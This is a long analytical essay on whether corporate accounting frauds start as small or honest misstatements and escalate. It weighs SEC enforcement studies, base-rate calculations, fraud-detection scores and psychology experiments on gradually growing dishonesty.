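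Each model uses at least seven variables to explain eight releases, so a chance pattern could easily look like a strong result. A large pay gap may also reflect a chief executive's power more than self-belief, and one who can set his or her own pay can probably overrule the accountants too.

The broad sample covered all industries from 1989 to 2001 and included 167 firms with releases. Schrand and Zechman counted a firm as overconfident if it showed at least two of four signs: investing more than its sales growth would predict, buying more companies than its industry peers, carrying more debt, and using convertible debt or preferred stock. Of the firms with releases, 61% were overconfident in the year before the misstatement, compared with 47% of the other observations. After adjusting for size, growth and profitability, the odds of a release were about one and a half times as high for overconfident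 firms. Releases were rare, at roughly three per thousand yearly observations.

Most of the effect came from heavy investment and acquisitions, which Jensen would expect at any overvalued company, whether or not its managers were overconfident. Another measure classed firms as overconfident if their chief executives kept stock options they could have cashed in at a profit. By this measure too, firms with releases were more often overconfident (67%, against 45% of the rest), though data existed for only 46 of them. But the option measure had a correlation of only 7% to 8% with the measures of firm behaviour, lower than one would expect if both captured the same trait.

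Later research raised another doubt about using stock options to measure overconfidence. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the standard options-based measure, which is similar to Schrand and Zechman's, with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Executives who held on to their options tended to have characteristics associated with both overconfidence and lower ability. This weakens the case that overconfidence caused the misstatements. It is less of a problem for the slippery slope explanation, because a less able manager may also make a bad estimate in good faith and then try to hide it.

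Neither of the larger samples separates frauds from misreporting, so an association between overconfidence and releases in general could come partly from executives who were confident they could steal without getting caught.

### How many began honestly?

Schrand and Zechman judged that 36 of the 49 cases began with an optimistic misstatement. The manager could have sincerely misjudged a bad debt, or knowingly overstated profit by a little, expecting either that next year's income would cover it or that nobody would find out. Only the sincere misjudgement is honest. The researchers did not claim that three quarters of accounting scandals start with an honest mistake, and they did not estimate how many of the 36 cases did.

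The researchers' account of the first year is unclear. They measured misstatements from the first year in which the SEC alleged one, and they describe the alleged misstatements as "intentional acts, not errors". Yet they also call the first year's amount "possibly unintentional". Both could be true if the honest overestimate came before the period the SEC described, but then the figures start too late to include it. Or the SEC may have looked back from a proven deception and treated an honest first year as part of it. In either case, the researchers inferred honesty from patterns in profits, pay and hiring.

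Few executives are described in the releases as bystanders. Schrand and Zechman could classify the roles of 103 executives across both groups. Of these, 73 had orchestrated the misstatement, 23 had participated and seven had been reckless in not knowing about it. Since only 32 of the executives worked at fraud firms, at least 41 of the 75 at misreporting firms must have been orchestrators. These are only allegations, and someone who orchestrated a misstatement in its third year may have believed the estimate in its first. Even so, this evidence doesn't justify putting the share of misstatements that began honestly at 75%, and the true share could be much lower.

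Interviews give more direct evidence of what managers thought, but people may excuse themselves. For *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 former senior finance executives who had been convicted in major accounting frauds. Their companies averaged over $8 billion in annual revenue. Most described getting involved in small steps. Some had trouble saying when they first did something wrong, and three still denied that they had.

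The interviewers identified five routes into fraud. One was nearly accidental, with wrongdoing a by-product of trying to repair a chaotic accounting system. Other executives took their cues from colleagues, complied with a superior or another colleague, or identified strongly with a core group. The fifth route was a deliberate decision to help the company and stay consistent with what the executive had already done. Gradual involvement was therefore common in these accounts, but an innocent first step was only one of the routes.

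Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they approached only convicted executives, who had had years to reflect. Such executives also have a reason to remember a slow slide rather than a decision. But all 13 had faced federal criminal charges, so if their memories are roughly accurate, gradual starts occur in criminal cases as well as in the milder ones that Schrand and Zechman called misreporting.

### Misstatements that were deliberate from the start

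Misstatements can grow even when the manager was never honest. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a manager who manipulates profit for personal gain from the outset. The manager doesn't know whether the monitor, such as an auditor or regulator, is effective. An effective monitor may catch a fraud, with a penalty that rises steeply with its size, and an ineffective one never will. So the manager starts small and takes each year without detection as a sign that the monitor is ineffective.

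Suppose, for example, that the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor is effective, and that an effective monitor would have a 30% chance of catching a fraud in any year. The manager then puts the chance of getting caught in the first year at 15%. After one year without detection, the manager's estimate of the chance that the monitor is effective falls to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%, which lowers the estimated risk for the next year to about 12%. After three years without detection, that risk is below 8%. A larger fraud that seemed too risky at the start may now look worthwhile.

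Cheynel and colleagues tested the idea on 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that had probably corrected intentional manipulation. The largest fifth accounted for 92% of the total misstated amount, measured relative to company size. The model predicts this lopsided distribution because the few frauds that escape detection for long enough become enormous. They also report direct evidence that misstatements grow over time and that the learning in the model occurs. Their results support the claim that misstatements grow, and even that earlier ones lead to later ones, but their explanation does not rely on optimism about the business.

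The two explanations would call for different remedies. If managers are overconfident, a board could watch for those who expect too much. If they are testing whether the monitor is effective, more frequent checks can backfire. Suppose an effective monitor in the example would catch 60% of frauds a year. More managers would be caught early, but one who wasn't caught in the first year would now put the chance that the monitor is effective at only 29%, and might escalate sooner.

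Other work suggests that the longest-lasting deceptions involve planning. In *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (2018), Black, Nilsson and colleagues studied 928 cases from 1982 to 2012 in which the SEC alleged anti-fraud violations. Misstatements that began in the first quarter of a financial year lasted over five quarters longer than the rest. The researchers took a first-quarter start as a sign of planning, since it gives managers the most time before the annual audit. Misstatements that affected more parts of the accounts also lasted longer. An earlier version, *Information Production and the Duration of Accounting Fraud* (2015), explicitly contrasted a "slippery slope", in which concealment efforts grow over time, with frauds that are complex from the start.

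Neither sign of planning is very reliable. A misstatement could start in the first quarter by chance, and an executive who was honestly optimistic about the year might well build that optimism into the first quarter's results. The number of affected accounts covers the whole episode, so a misstatement that began with one estimate and spread would score as high as one that involved many accounts from the start. The findings show that planned frauds probably make up a good part of the long-lasting cases, but they don't rule out that others began by accident.

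Some researchers use this gradual pattern to predict misreporting. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) presents a model that uses increasingly aggressive accounting within the rules as a warning sign, and reports that the model would have given four years' notice at HP. Such a warning may be useful, but it doesn't show that the permitted choices caused the misreporting.

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first step matters by varying it in an experiment with practising Dutch financial controllers and executive MBA students. Some participants first had to decide whether to break a minor rule about marketing items, which would not have harmed investors. When the fictional finance chief was kind to employees and relaxed about profits, participants were willing to misreport earnings whether or not they had faced this decision. A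 harsh finance chief did not make the minor breach more likely to lead to misreporting either. The researchers concluded that many assumptions about the slippery slope deserve questioning. However, the minor breach had no effect on later profits, so participants never faced the reversal or the inflated target that follow a real overestimate.

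## How often small earnings management ends in fraud

Schrand and Zechman judged that 36 of their 49 cases, or 73%, began with an optimistic misstatement. That figure describes how firms that got into trouble started out. A finance director tempted to trim a bad-debt estimate needs to know what share of all firms that make such adjustments end up in serious trouble. That share could be much lower, because the 73% leaves out firms that made them and never got into trouble.

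Enforcement files can answer only the first question, because they leave out the firms that stayed out of trouble. Answering the second also requires the share of all firms that become cases and the share that manage earnings. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, combines them:

**chance that a firm managing its earnings becomes a case = share of cases that began small × share of all firms that become cases ÷ share of all firms that manage earnings**

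Suppose that 73% of cases began small, 1% of firms become cases and 20% manage earnings. Out of 10,000 firms, 100 become cases, and 73 of those began small. Since 2,000 firms manage earnings, the chance that one of them becomes a case is 73 ÷ 2,000, or about 3.7%. The other 27 cases come from the 8,000 firms that don't manage earnings, so their chance is about 0.3%. In this example, firms that manage earnings are about eleven times as likely to become cases as firms that don't, but more than 96% of them never become cases.

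The 1% is an assumed round number. The 73% fits the formula only loosely, because some of those 36 managers may have made honest misjudgements, which aren't earnings management.

### How common is earnings management?

The 20% comes from people who prepare accounts. In *Earnings quality* (2013), Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who thought that about a fifth of firms manage earnings in any given period. In *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (2016), by the same researchers, nearly 400 finance chiefs gave the same share for firms that intentionally distort profit while staying within GAAP, and put the typical distortion at 10% of reported profit. The aggressive café supplier who chose 4% over 5% moved profit by only about 2%, so the finance chiefs meant larger distortions than a small change to one estimate.

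These are finance chiefs' opinions about other companies. They know how companies manage earnings and have less reason to protect their peers than themselves, but they can't see other firms' books. The chance in the illustration depends heavily on their guess, falling to 1.8% if 40% of firms manage earnings and rising to 7.3% if only 10% do.

The survey also covers a single period, but a slide into fraud takes years. If different firms make up the 20% each year, many more will have managed earnings at some point in a decade. If half of all firms do so, and 3% of all firms become fraud cases over the same ten years, the chance that a firm that managed earnings becomes a case is 73% × 3% ÷ 50%, or 4.4%.

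### Frauds that nobody caught

Known frauds are only part of the total. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

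The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only frauds that started before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the managers could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, the share of frauds normally detected equals the share of other companies where fraud was found divided by the share of former clients where it was found.

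That ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restatements that corrected more than clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. Dyck and colleagues based their best estimate on the first two, because new auditors were most likely to find that sort of misconduct. They concluded that a third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Some frauds at Andersen's former clients presumably stayed hidden even then, which would make the true detection rate lower.

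From 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that Andersen did not just have worse clients. It is harder to rule out that nervous new auditors treated borderline accounting as misconduct, which would make the hidden share look too large.

If the 1% in the illustration covers only a third of the frauds, the true share is 3%, and the chance that a firm managing its earnings commits fraud rises from 3.7% to 11%. This assumes that undetected frauds began small as often as detected ones did. The chance could range from 3.7%, if no undetected frauds began small, to nearly 14%, if all of them did.

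Dyck and colleagues also estimated how common misconduct was among large companies in an average year between 1998 and 2005. The table shows the formula's results with their figures in place of the assumed 1%. The 73% and the 20% are unchanged.

| What counts as a case | Share of large firms | Implied share of firms that manage earnings | Implied share of other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatements in SEC releases | 2.6% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
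| The same, with undetected cases added | 5% | 18% | 1.7% |
| Alleged securities fraud, detected or not | 10% | 37% | 3.4% |
| Accounting violations, detected or not | 41% | 150% | – |

The result in the last row is impossible. If 41% of firms break the accounting rules and only 20% manage earnings, then at most 49% of the violators can be earnings managers, so the 73% figure cannot hold for violations in general. Either the finance chiefs' estimate of 20% is far too low or many of the violations were unintended. Dyck and colleagues concede that they could not establish intent for any of their measures.

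The 37% is also doubtful. The lawsuits behind it include cases with no false accounting, such as the auction house Sotheby's failure to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price fixing. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that earlier research estimated the true incidence of corporate fraud at 10% to 18%, and at 18% the formula would give 66%. These figures do not justify concluding that most firms that shade an estimate are committing fraud. The 73% came from 49 SEC cases, so the first two rows are the closest match, though still a poor one. Even these rows describe firms in the same year and do not show whether the earnings management or the misstatement came first.

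### What the firms looked like beforehand

Researchers can also measure earnings management before a misstatement and compare the firms with others, rather than rely on a judgement about how 49 cases began. In *How Do Restatements Begin?* (2010), Ettredge, Scholz and colleagues looked for "balance sheet bloat", meaning unusually high balances in short-term accounts such as unpaid customer bills and inventory, which can result from past optimistic estimates. Bloat increased steadily at firms that later issued clearly fraudulent accounts. Firms whose restatements did not clearly involve fraud accumulated less of it, which Ettredge and colleagues took as a sign of "meaningful, but not pervasive" earnings management at those firms.

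Dechow and colleagues found that accruals were about as high before misstatements as during them. At 263 firms with SEC releases, short-term accruals averaged 6.8% of total assets in earlier years and 6.9% in the misstated years, compared with 0.7% for listed companies generally. A broader measure that includes long-term items fell from 17.3% in the earlier years to 12.0% in the misstated years.

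High early accruals fit the idea that managers used up their permitted choices first, but Dechow and colleagues offer two other explanations. Managers may already have been manipulating the accounts in those years in ways the SEC couldn't prove. Or they may have built up inventory and sold more on credit because they expected growth, then resorted to manipulation when it didn't come. In that case, the first mistake was a business decision, and the early accounts could have been accurate.

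*Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope* (Chu, Dechow and colleagues, 2018) examines 136 firms that the SEC accused of misstating annual profit between 1985 and 2010. In the three years before the misstatement, these firms met or beat analysts' profit forecasts in 86% of quarters. The figure was 75% for other listed firms and 78% for firms with similar size, profit growth, debt and market valuation.

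The accused firms beat forecasts by less as the misstatement approached. The median firm beat the forecast by 21 cents a share three years before the misstatement and by 7 cents in the final year before it. The margin was smaller during the misstatement, and afterwards the firms typically missed the forecast. This looks like managers struggling to keep up a record of beating forecasts, although slowing growth would also shrink the margin at an honest firm. When Chu and colleagues compared the accused firms with the matched group, they found no sign that overconfidence mattered, which further weakens Schrand and Zechman's explanation.

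A strong record of beating forecasts is weak evidence that a particular firm misstated its results, because many other firms have the same record. Accused firms beat forecasts in all four quarters in 55% of their misstated years, compared with 43% of years for other firms. The sample has 392 misstated years and 43,939 others, so about 215 misstated years and 18,900 others had four beats. A year with four beats therefore had about a 1.1% chance of being misstated, compared with 0.9% for all years.

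### A test that looks forward

All three studies started with firms already known to have misstated their accounts and worked backwards. *Prevention is Better than Cure* instead scored US listed companies at the end of each year using only information that was public by then, flagged the risky ones, and checked which of them later misreported.

Their score relies on Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many naturally occurring data sets begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. When managers adjust accounts, for good reasons or bad, they disturb this pattern. The researchers measured the disturbance every quarter and treated a run of unusually high readings as a slippery slope.

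In tests on data from 2011 to 2017, the model flagged 91% of the firms that first misreported a year later and 30% of the firms that did not misreport. Of the flagged firms, 36% went on to misreport, but that mostly means they restated their accounts. Of the 5,676 misreporting firms in the whole sample, 4,783 had only restated, and 121 of those restatements related to fraud. When the researchers limited the test to fraud, 3.2% of the flagged firms went on to commit it, or about 30 false alarms for every fraud.

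This is close to the 3.7% in the illustration, but partly by coincidence, since an unusual pattern of digits is not the same as earnings management. The published rates imply that slightly over 1% of the firms in the fraud test went on to commit fraud, so flagged firms had a little under three times the average risk.

Some apparent false alarms will turn out to be correct. Of the 1,267 firms flagged at the end of 2017, almost none had a known case of misreporting by 2020, but about a quarter did by June 2024. The researchers did not give the equivalent figure for fraud.

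The model's developers make a stronger claim about the slope than their results support. In CoBS Insights' *Predicting Fraud Before It Happens* (2026), they describe a steady increase in human intervention before fraud, a pattern "much less pronounced" in firms that do not go on to commit it. But in the year before they misreported, 51% of firms had raised readings in at least three of four quarters, compared with 37% of firms with no known misreporting.

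Joanne Horton of Warwick Business School, one of the model's developers, told Global Finance in *Forecasting Future Fraud* that fraud is "never a cliff edge but always a slippery slope". The model missed about a tenth of frauds a year ahead, so its results can't show that this is always true. Horton also said that flagged firms keep being flagged until they go bankrupt or commit fraud. Given the 3.2%, that could be true only if a very large number of them went bankrupt or committed undetected fraud.

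The score also probably does not measure escalation. A quarter counts as an increase if its reading is above the average of all the firm's earlier quarters, so readings of 10, 16, 15 and 14 would count as three increases in a row, although the last two are declines. The length of the run also adds little to the estimated risk of misreporting. Each extra quarter increased that risk by about 2%, whereas a raised reading in the current quarter multiplied it by 2.6 to 3.6.

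The researchers also multiply each reading by the number of items in the accounts, because longer accounts tend to follow Benford's law more closely. Firms that later misreported listed 123 items on average, compared with 98 for other firms. Before the multiplication, their readings were lower than other firms', the opposite of what the theory predicts. The multiplied score may partly reflect accounts getting longer, perhaps because the business is growing.

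More familiar signs of earnings management did worse. A model using the financial ratios that Dechow and colleagues developed to detect misstatements caught 93% of misreporting firms a year ahead, but correctly cleared only 38% of those that did not misreport. On the same firms, the digit-based version cleared 79%. When the model used unusual accruals, only 18% of the firms it flagged went on to misreport, under a broad definition that includes restatements. These signs are so common that a model built on them flags most of the stock market.

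### The gambles that paid off

A manager who overstates profit in a bad year is hoping for a better year to make up the difference, and the SEC rarely learns of the cases where that happens. Chu and colleagues searched news reports for what prompted the SEC to investigate their 136 firms. A restatement prompted 58% of the investigations and a shareholder lawsuit another 13%. A run of beaten forecasts prompted none. The SEC mostly investigates after something has visibly gone wrong, which means the manager's hoped-for recovery has not come.

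This makes misstatements in the files look more likely to grow than they are. Suppose 1,000 firms each overstate profit by 5. At 800 of them, business recovers and the misstatement stays at 5. At 150 it grows to 10 before it stops, and at 50 it reaches 20. Suppose also that larger misstatements are much easier to discover.

| Largest misstatement | Firms | Chance of discovery | Cases in the files |
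|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 10 | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | 60% | 30 |

A researcher who read the resulting 53 files would find that the misstatement had grown in 45 of them, or 85%. Across all 1,000 firms, it grew at only 200, or 20%. Although each file would be accurate, together they would make growth seem about four times as common as it was.

The same selection could make small beginnings less common among SEC cases than among all misstatements. This would happen if the missing firms all began small, as in this example, while other frauds began at full size and usually came to light. Counting the missing firms would then strengthen the claim that misstatements start small but weaken the claim that they grow.

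No one knows how many such firms there are. Some undetected misstatements faded away, but others may have kept growing under managers who were good at hiding them. The misstatements that emerged at Andersen's former clients would be a better sample, because many came to light because the auditor collapsed, not because the client itself failed. Dyck and colleagues counted those misstatements but did not trace how each had grown.

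### Why a small chance can still matter

A probability of 3% or 4% can still help an auditor with hundreds of clients decide where to look first. Dechow and colleagues designed their F-score for this purpose. It uses signs such as accruals, soft assets and falling returns to estimate a firm's chance of misstatement, then divides that by the average chance, so a score of 1 is average. Even high scores mean low probabilities, because the SEC had identified misstatements in only 0.37% of the yearly accounts in the study. Enron's accounts for 2000 scored 2.76, which corresponds to a chance of about 1%.

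| Accounts the auditor checks | Number of yearly accounts | Known misstatements | Accounts checked per misstatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133,461 | 494 | 270 |
| F-score above 1 | 48,621 | 339 | 143 |
| F-score above 2.45 | 6,758 | 93 | 73 |

An auditor who examines only the accounts with the highest scores finds one misstatement in every 73 sets of accounts instead of one in every 270, but misses four fifths of the misstatements. With the lower cut-off, the auditor catches two thirds of them but has to examine over a third of all accounts. Dechow and colleagues expect auditors to prefer more false alarms, because missing a misstatement can bring lawsuits and penalties, while wrongly suspecting a client costs at most that client's fees. The score describes the misstated year itself, so it helps auditors detect a misstatement but may not give them time to prevent one.

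For screening, it doesn't matter whether small manipulations cause larger ones or the same managers are inclined to do both. An auditor who sees the café supplier's bad-debt allowance drop from 5% to 4% can reasonably ask for the evidence behind it, because that takes only an hour. Boards that dismissed their finance directors over the same change would, on the illustrative figures, be wrong about 26 times for every fraud they prevented.

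## Experiments in which dishonesty grows step by step

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to face temptation in steps or at full size from the start. Company records don't allow this comparison, because they can't show what a manager would have done without the first small misstatement. Experiments also include people who never cheat, who are missing from the SEC's files. Volunteers cheated more after a gradual build-up in some of these experiments, but in others the build-up made no difference or made serious cheating less likely.

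### Moral disengagement

Most people think of themselves as honest, and cheating threatens that belief. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) summarises the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people get around this conflict. Someone who wants to cheat can shift the responsibility to others or find a reason why the act is acceptable, and so feel less of the guilt that would normally deter them. Bandura called this moral disengagement. Reeck and Ariely treat it as a temporary state that ordinary people can enter, not as a fixed trait of bad people.

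The manager at the café furniture supplier who records 3% for bad debts while believing the right figure is 5% can easily use this kind of reasoning. The manager can think that the auditor approved the figure, that other firms stretch theirs much further, and that a healthy profit reassures the bank and protects the staff's jobs.

Bandura also argued that people reproach themselves less as they repeat an act, and eventually calmly do things they would once have refused to do. Small steps should make this easier, because each act is only slightly worse than the last and so needs only a slightly better excuse.

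If Bandura is right, people should cheat more over time even when their earlier cheating has left no shortfall to cover. Laboratory games are a good way to test this because gains from cheating in one round don't reverse in later rounds.

### From 25 cents to $2.50

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by the management researchers David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian, tested the idea in four experiments. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 college students worked through three rounds of maths problems. After each round, they marked their own work and took their pay from an envelope. The researchers varied the pay for each correct answer.

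| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The students discarded their worksheets before leaving and had no reason to think anyone could check them, but a hidden code let the researchers match each worksheet to the answers the student had claimed. Students in the gradual condition cheated at twice the rate of those in the other two conditions.

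By round three everyone faced the same $2.50, so the incentive in that round can't explain a difference between the conditions. Getting used to paying themselves can't explain why students in the gradual condition differed from those on constant pay, because both groups had the same amount of practice. But with 73 students split across three conditions, each had only about 24, so a few people's behaviour could strongly affect the results.

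The researchers set the pay, and the students decided whether to cheat. The result therefore supports the claim that people cheat more when temptation rises in steps, but it is weaker evidence that the first act of cheating caused the later ones. A student who was honest at 25 cents could still have cheated at $2.50, perhaps because two raises made the last round seem the most important.

Welsh and his co-authors concluded that small indiscretions "may snowball into major violations over time if left unchecked", but the worst violation their students could commit was claiming $2.50 for some problems they hadn't solved.

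### Fifty rounds of dots

Another of the four experiments used a task common in psychological studies of cheating. Dots flash on both sides of a line for about a second, and the participant reports which side had more. One side pays better, whether or not the answer is correct. When the low-paying side has more dots, the participant can earn more by lying.

In Reeck and Ariely's study, 92 people played 50 rounds of this game. In the gradual condition, chances to profit from a false answer became more frequent as the game went on. In the abrupt condition, those chances appeared only in the last five rounds. The last five rounds were the same for everyone, but people in the gradual condition cheated more in them.

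Participants in the gradual condition may also have learned that cheating was safe, because they had given false answers, or had the chance to, and nobody had objected. Someone whose first chance came in round 46 had no such experience. A person who learns that cheating is safe will cheat more without needing a new excuse. The manager in Cheynel and colleagues' model learns in much the same way.

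To test whether excuses mattered, the researchers stopped the game just before the last rounds and asked participants how far they agreed with four statements. Two of these were that choosing the wrong side is acceptable if a person had a good reason, and that it is no big deal compared with how grossly people misrepresent themselves elsewhere. People in the gradual condition agreed more, and people who agreed more went on to cheat more. The gradual build-up therefore appears to affect cheating partly through the excuses, a pattern statisticians call mediation.

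The order of events is a problem for that conclusion. Reeck and Ariely later found that every participant who gave the better-paid answer in all the final rounds had begun that unbroken run before the questions about excuses. In the gradual condition, at least, those people had probably been cheating for some time when the researchers asked whether cheating was all right. The researchers randomly assigned people to a gradual or abrupt build-up, but they only measured the excuses, so the excuses may have led to the cheating or resulted from it.

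Some of the statements may not capture excuses. For example, an honest participant who found the task hard could agree with the statement that people shouldn't be held accountable for wrong answers "given how quickly the dots disappeared".

Welsh and his co-authors also tested a remedy in one experiment. Some participants first did an exercise designed to create a "prevention focus", a frame of mind in which people concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes. They completed words such as "secure" and "vigilance", wrote down an outcome they badly wanted to avoid, and described how they would avoid it. These participants cheated less in the final period, and the gradual build-up had less effect on them.

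The result is encouraging for anyone who designs ethics training, but it has more than one possible explanation. The exercise may have made excuses harder to believe. It may also have made people worry about getting caught, since someone who has just spelled out "vigilance" could reasonably wonder whether they are being watched. An employer might not care which explanation is right, but the difference matters for the theory because only the first involves moral disengagement.

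*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* describes a 2014 accounting working paper by Brown, Rennekamp and colleagues, in which some people misreported more when their pay incentives rose gradually than when they rose abruptly. The four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite, with people more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away.

### Lying about a jar of pennies

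In the experiments by Welsh and his co-authors, the temptation grew. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot, neuroscientists at University College London, led a team that included Ariely and tested whether lies would grow if the temptation stayed the same.

Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* (2016) describes the task. Participants saw a sharp photograph of a glass jar holding between £15 and £35 in pennies. They then advised a partner, who supposedly had a smaller picture and less time, on how much money the jar contained. The partner was an actor. In one block of trials, both people would earn more if the partner's estimate was accurate, so the participant had no reason to lie. In other blocks, the researchers changed the payment rule, and the participant believed the partner hadn't been told. A participant who valued a jar at £20 under the rule that rewarded accuracy and advised £27 under another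 had exaggerated by £7.

Each block had 60 trials. The participants got no feedback, and the researchers told them that only one trial, picked at random, would count towards their pay, though everyone actually received a fixed amount. The researchers didn't tell them how much any trial was supposedly worth, so they couldn't have been telling bigger lies to keep up with a growing reward.

| Who gained if the partner guessed too high | Average exaggeration | Did it grow over the block? |
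|---|---|---|
| Participant gained, partner lost | about £7 | yes |
| Both gained | about £13 | yes |
| Partner gained, participant lost | about zero | no |

People lied most when the lie helped both sides, but the lies grew whenever the participant stood to gain. The last row is hard to interpret by itself, because people who aren't lying have no lies that could grow. The team therefore ran a second experiment with 25 new participants, in which a lie could benefit one person without affecting the other. Participants lied to benefit their partner as well as themselves, but only the lies that benefited themselves grew. The second experiment partly replicates the first, though the same team ran both. It is also evidence against boredom or fatigue as the explanation, since these would presumably have affected both kinds of lie.

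Engelmann and Fehr (2016) describe "a small but gradual increase" in the lies in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the journal that published the experiment. The average lie rose quite steadily with trial number, with a correlation of 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both gained. But averaging across 55 people smooths out most of the individual variation, so these correlations don't mean that nearly everyone escalated. When the experimenters asked participants in the first experiment to describe their strategy, none said they had tried to exaggerate more and more. If they answered candidly, they didn't plan the increase, unlike the calculating manager in Cheynel and colleagues' model.

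Some participants may have seen through the set-up, and a participant who thinks the partner is fake isn't cheating anyone. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers revealed that the partner was an actor and asked participants whether they had suspected it. They excluded the ten of the original 35 who said yes, though some of those ten may have claimed a suspicion they never had, because people don't like to admit being fooled. In the first experiment, the researchers had asked only a vaguer question and excluded one person for suspicion.

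Accountants who misstate profit usually do so for a company as well as for themselves. If lies grow only when the liar gains, a bookkeeper who adjusts an entry purely to help a colleague should be less likely to tell bigger lies over time than an executive with a bonus at stake. Most corporate misstatements probably resemble the case in which both sides gain, at least while the misstatement lasts.

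### What the brain scans add

Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain. These regions responded less to a lie of a given size late in the block than early on. The more the response per pound of exaggeration dropped from one trial to the next, the more the participant tended to increase the next lie. Both patterns appeared when lying benefited the participant at the partner's expense, and neither appeared when it cost the participant money.

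Sharot's interpretation, according to Scientific American, is that people feel bad the first time they cheat, which limits how much they cheat, but the feeling fades with repetition and they cheat more. That would be a physical counterpart to the fading self-reproach that Bandura describes.

The scans don't measure guilt, though. The amygdala responds to many kinds of emotional event, and Engelmann and Fehr wanted future studies to measure bodily arousal and record what people said they felt. The prediction from one trial to the next also has a statistical weakness. Both the fall in brain response and the growth of the next lie are calculated partly from the size of the current lie, which can create a correlation by itself. The pattern didn't appear when lying was costly, which is some reassurance, but people hardly lied in that condition.

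Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who took no part in the work, told Scientific American that the results needed to be replicated in a larger sample and that researchers should examine other brain regions involved in emotion. Twenty-five people is a small sample on which to base a biological explanation of fraud. The slippery-slope account does not depend on that explanation, however. If the amygdala finding turned out to be a fluke, the lies would still have grown, and that growth would need another explanation.

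### Cheating on every trial

Reeck and Ariely asked whether people who cheat now and then eventually start cheating all the time. They report six experiments, three of their own and three reanalysed from other published work.

The first was a pilot with 36 students, who played 100 rounds of the dots game for practice and another 100 for money. Answering "right" paid 5 cents and answering "left" paid half a cent. When there were more dots on the left, students wrongly chose the right 9% of the time in practice and 51% of the time for money. Reeck and Ariely classified 19 of the 36 as having switched to continuous cheating. The starting point of these students' unbroken runs of better-paid answers ranged from the third round to the 89th.

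Those figures depend on how Reeck and Ariely defined continuous cheating. A participant counted as a continuous cheater if they gave the better-paid answer on all of the last 10% of trials where it was false, and on every trial in between. Reeck and Ariely acknowledge that the 10% was arbitrary, though they used it in all six experiments.

In the second experiment, only 40 trials offered a reason to lie, so the final 10% was four trials. Suppose someone lies on a random 80% of such trials throughout the experiment and always chooses the better-paid answer when it is true. That person has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of lying on all of the last four, and would then meet the definition of a transition even though their behaviour never changed.

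People may also cheat more just because a game is about to end. Reeck and Ariely cite experiments by Effron and colleagues (2015), who found that participants cheated more when they believed they had reached their last chance to do so, apparently to avoid regretting missing it. Effron and colleagues thought this might apply only to series of fewer than 20 opportunities. Still, a definition based on the end of the game is more exposed to this effect than one based on the whole game.

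In the second experiment, 15 of 78 students met the definition of continuous cheating, but the researchers could compare behaviour before and after the switch for only nine of them. The other six had apparently cheated continuously from the start, or nearly so. The nine had already lied on 47% of the relevant trials before they switched, against 18% for students who never did. This looks more like a difference between people than a slide that could happen to anyone. The pilot results point the other way, since future continuous cheaters began by cheating at a rate of 29%, against 23% for the others, a gap that could easily be chance.

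Participants answered faster once they were cheating continuously. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the participants had stopped thinking about each decision. That is plausible, but the continuous cheating always came later in the game, and people also get faster at most tasks with practice.

### Stopping, and seeing the score

After the paid round in the second experiment, the students were told they would play once more and could either keep the unequal rates or take 2.5 cents for every answer. At the unequal rates, an honest player would earn $3.20 and a player who always chose the better-paid side would earn $5. Equal pay came to $2.50 however a player answered, so choosing it removed the temptation to cheat but cost at least 70 cents.

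More than half of the students chose equal pay, including five of the 15 continuous cheaters. The students who switched stopped favouring one side, as expected when neither side paid more. Reeck and Ariely suggest that an interruption that forces a choice may help people stop cheating, but they concede that they can't establish this, because the students picked their own pay scheme.

The third experiment did use random assignment, and it produced the most useful of the new results. Seventy-nine people played the dots game with a running total on the screen, which showed 40 of them how much they had earned and the other 39 how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Eighteen of those who saw their earnings ended up cheating continuously, compared with four of those who saw their answer counts.

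Reeck and Ariely conclude that making people's behaviour visible to them holds back moral disengagement. But everyone saw either a tally of answers or a growing pile of money, so it's also possible that the money encouraged cheating and the tally had no effect. Under either explanation, the choice of display made a large difference. An auditor's retrospective review might help in a similar way, by showing managers which way their past estimates have leaned.

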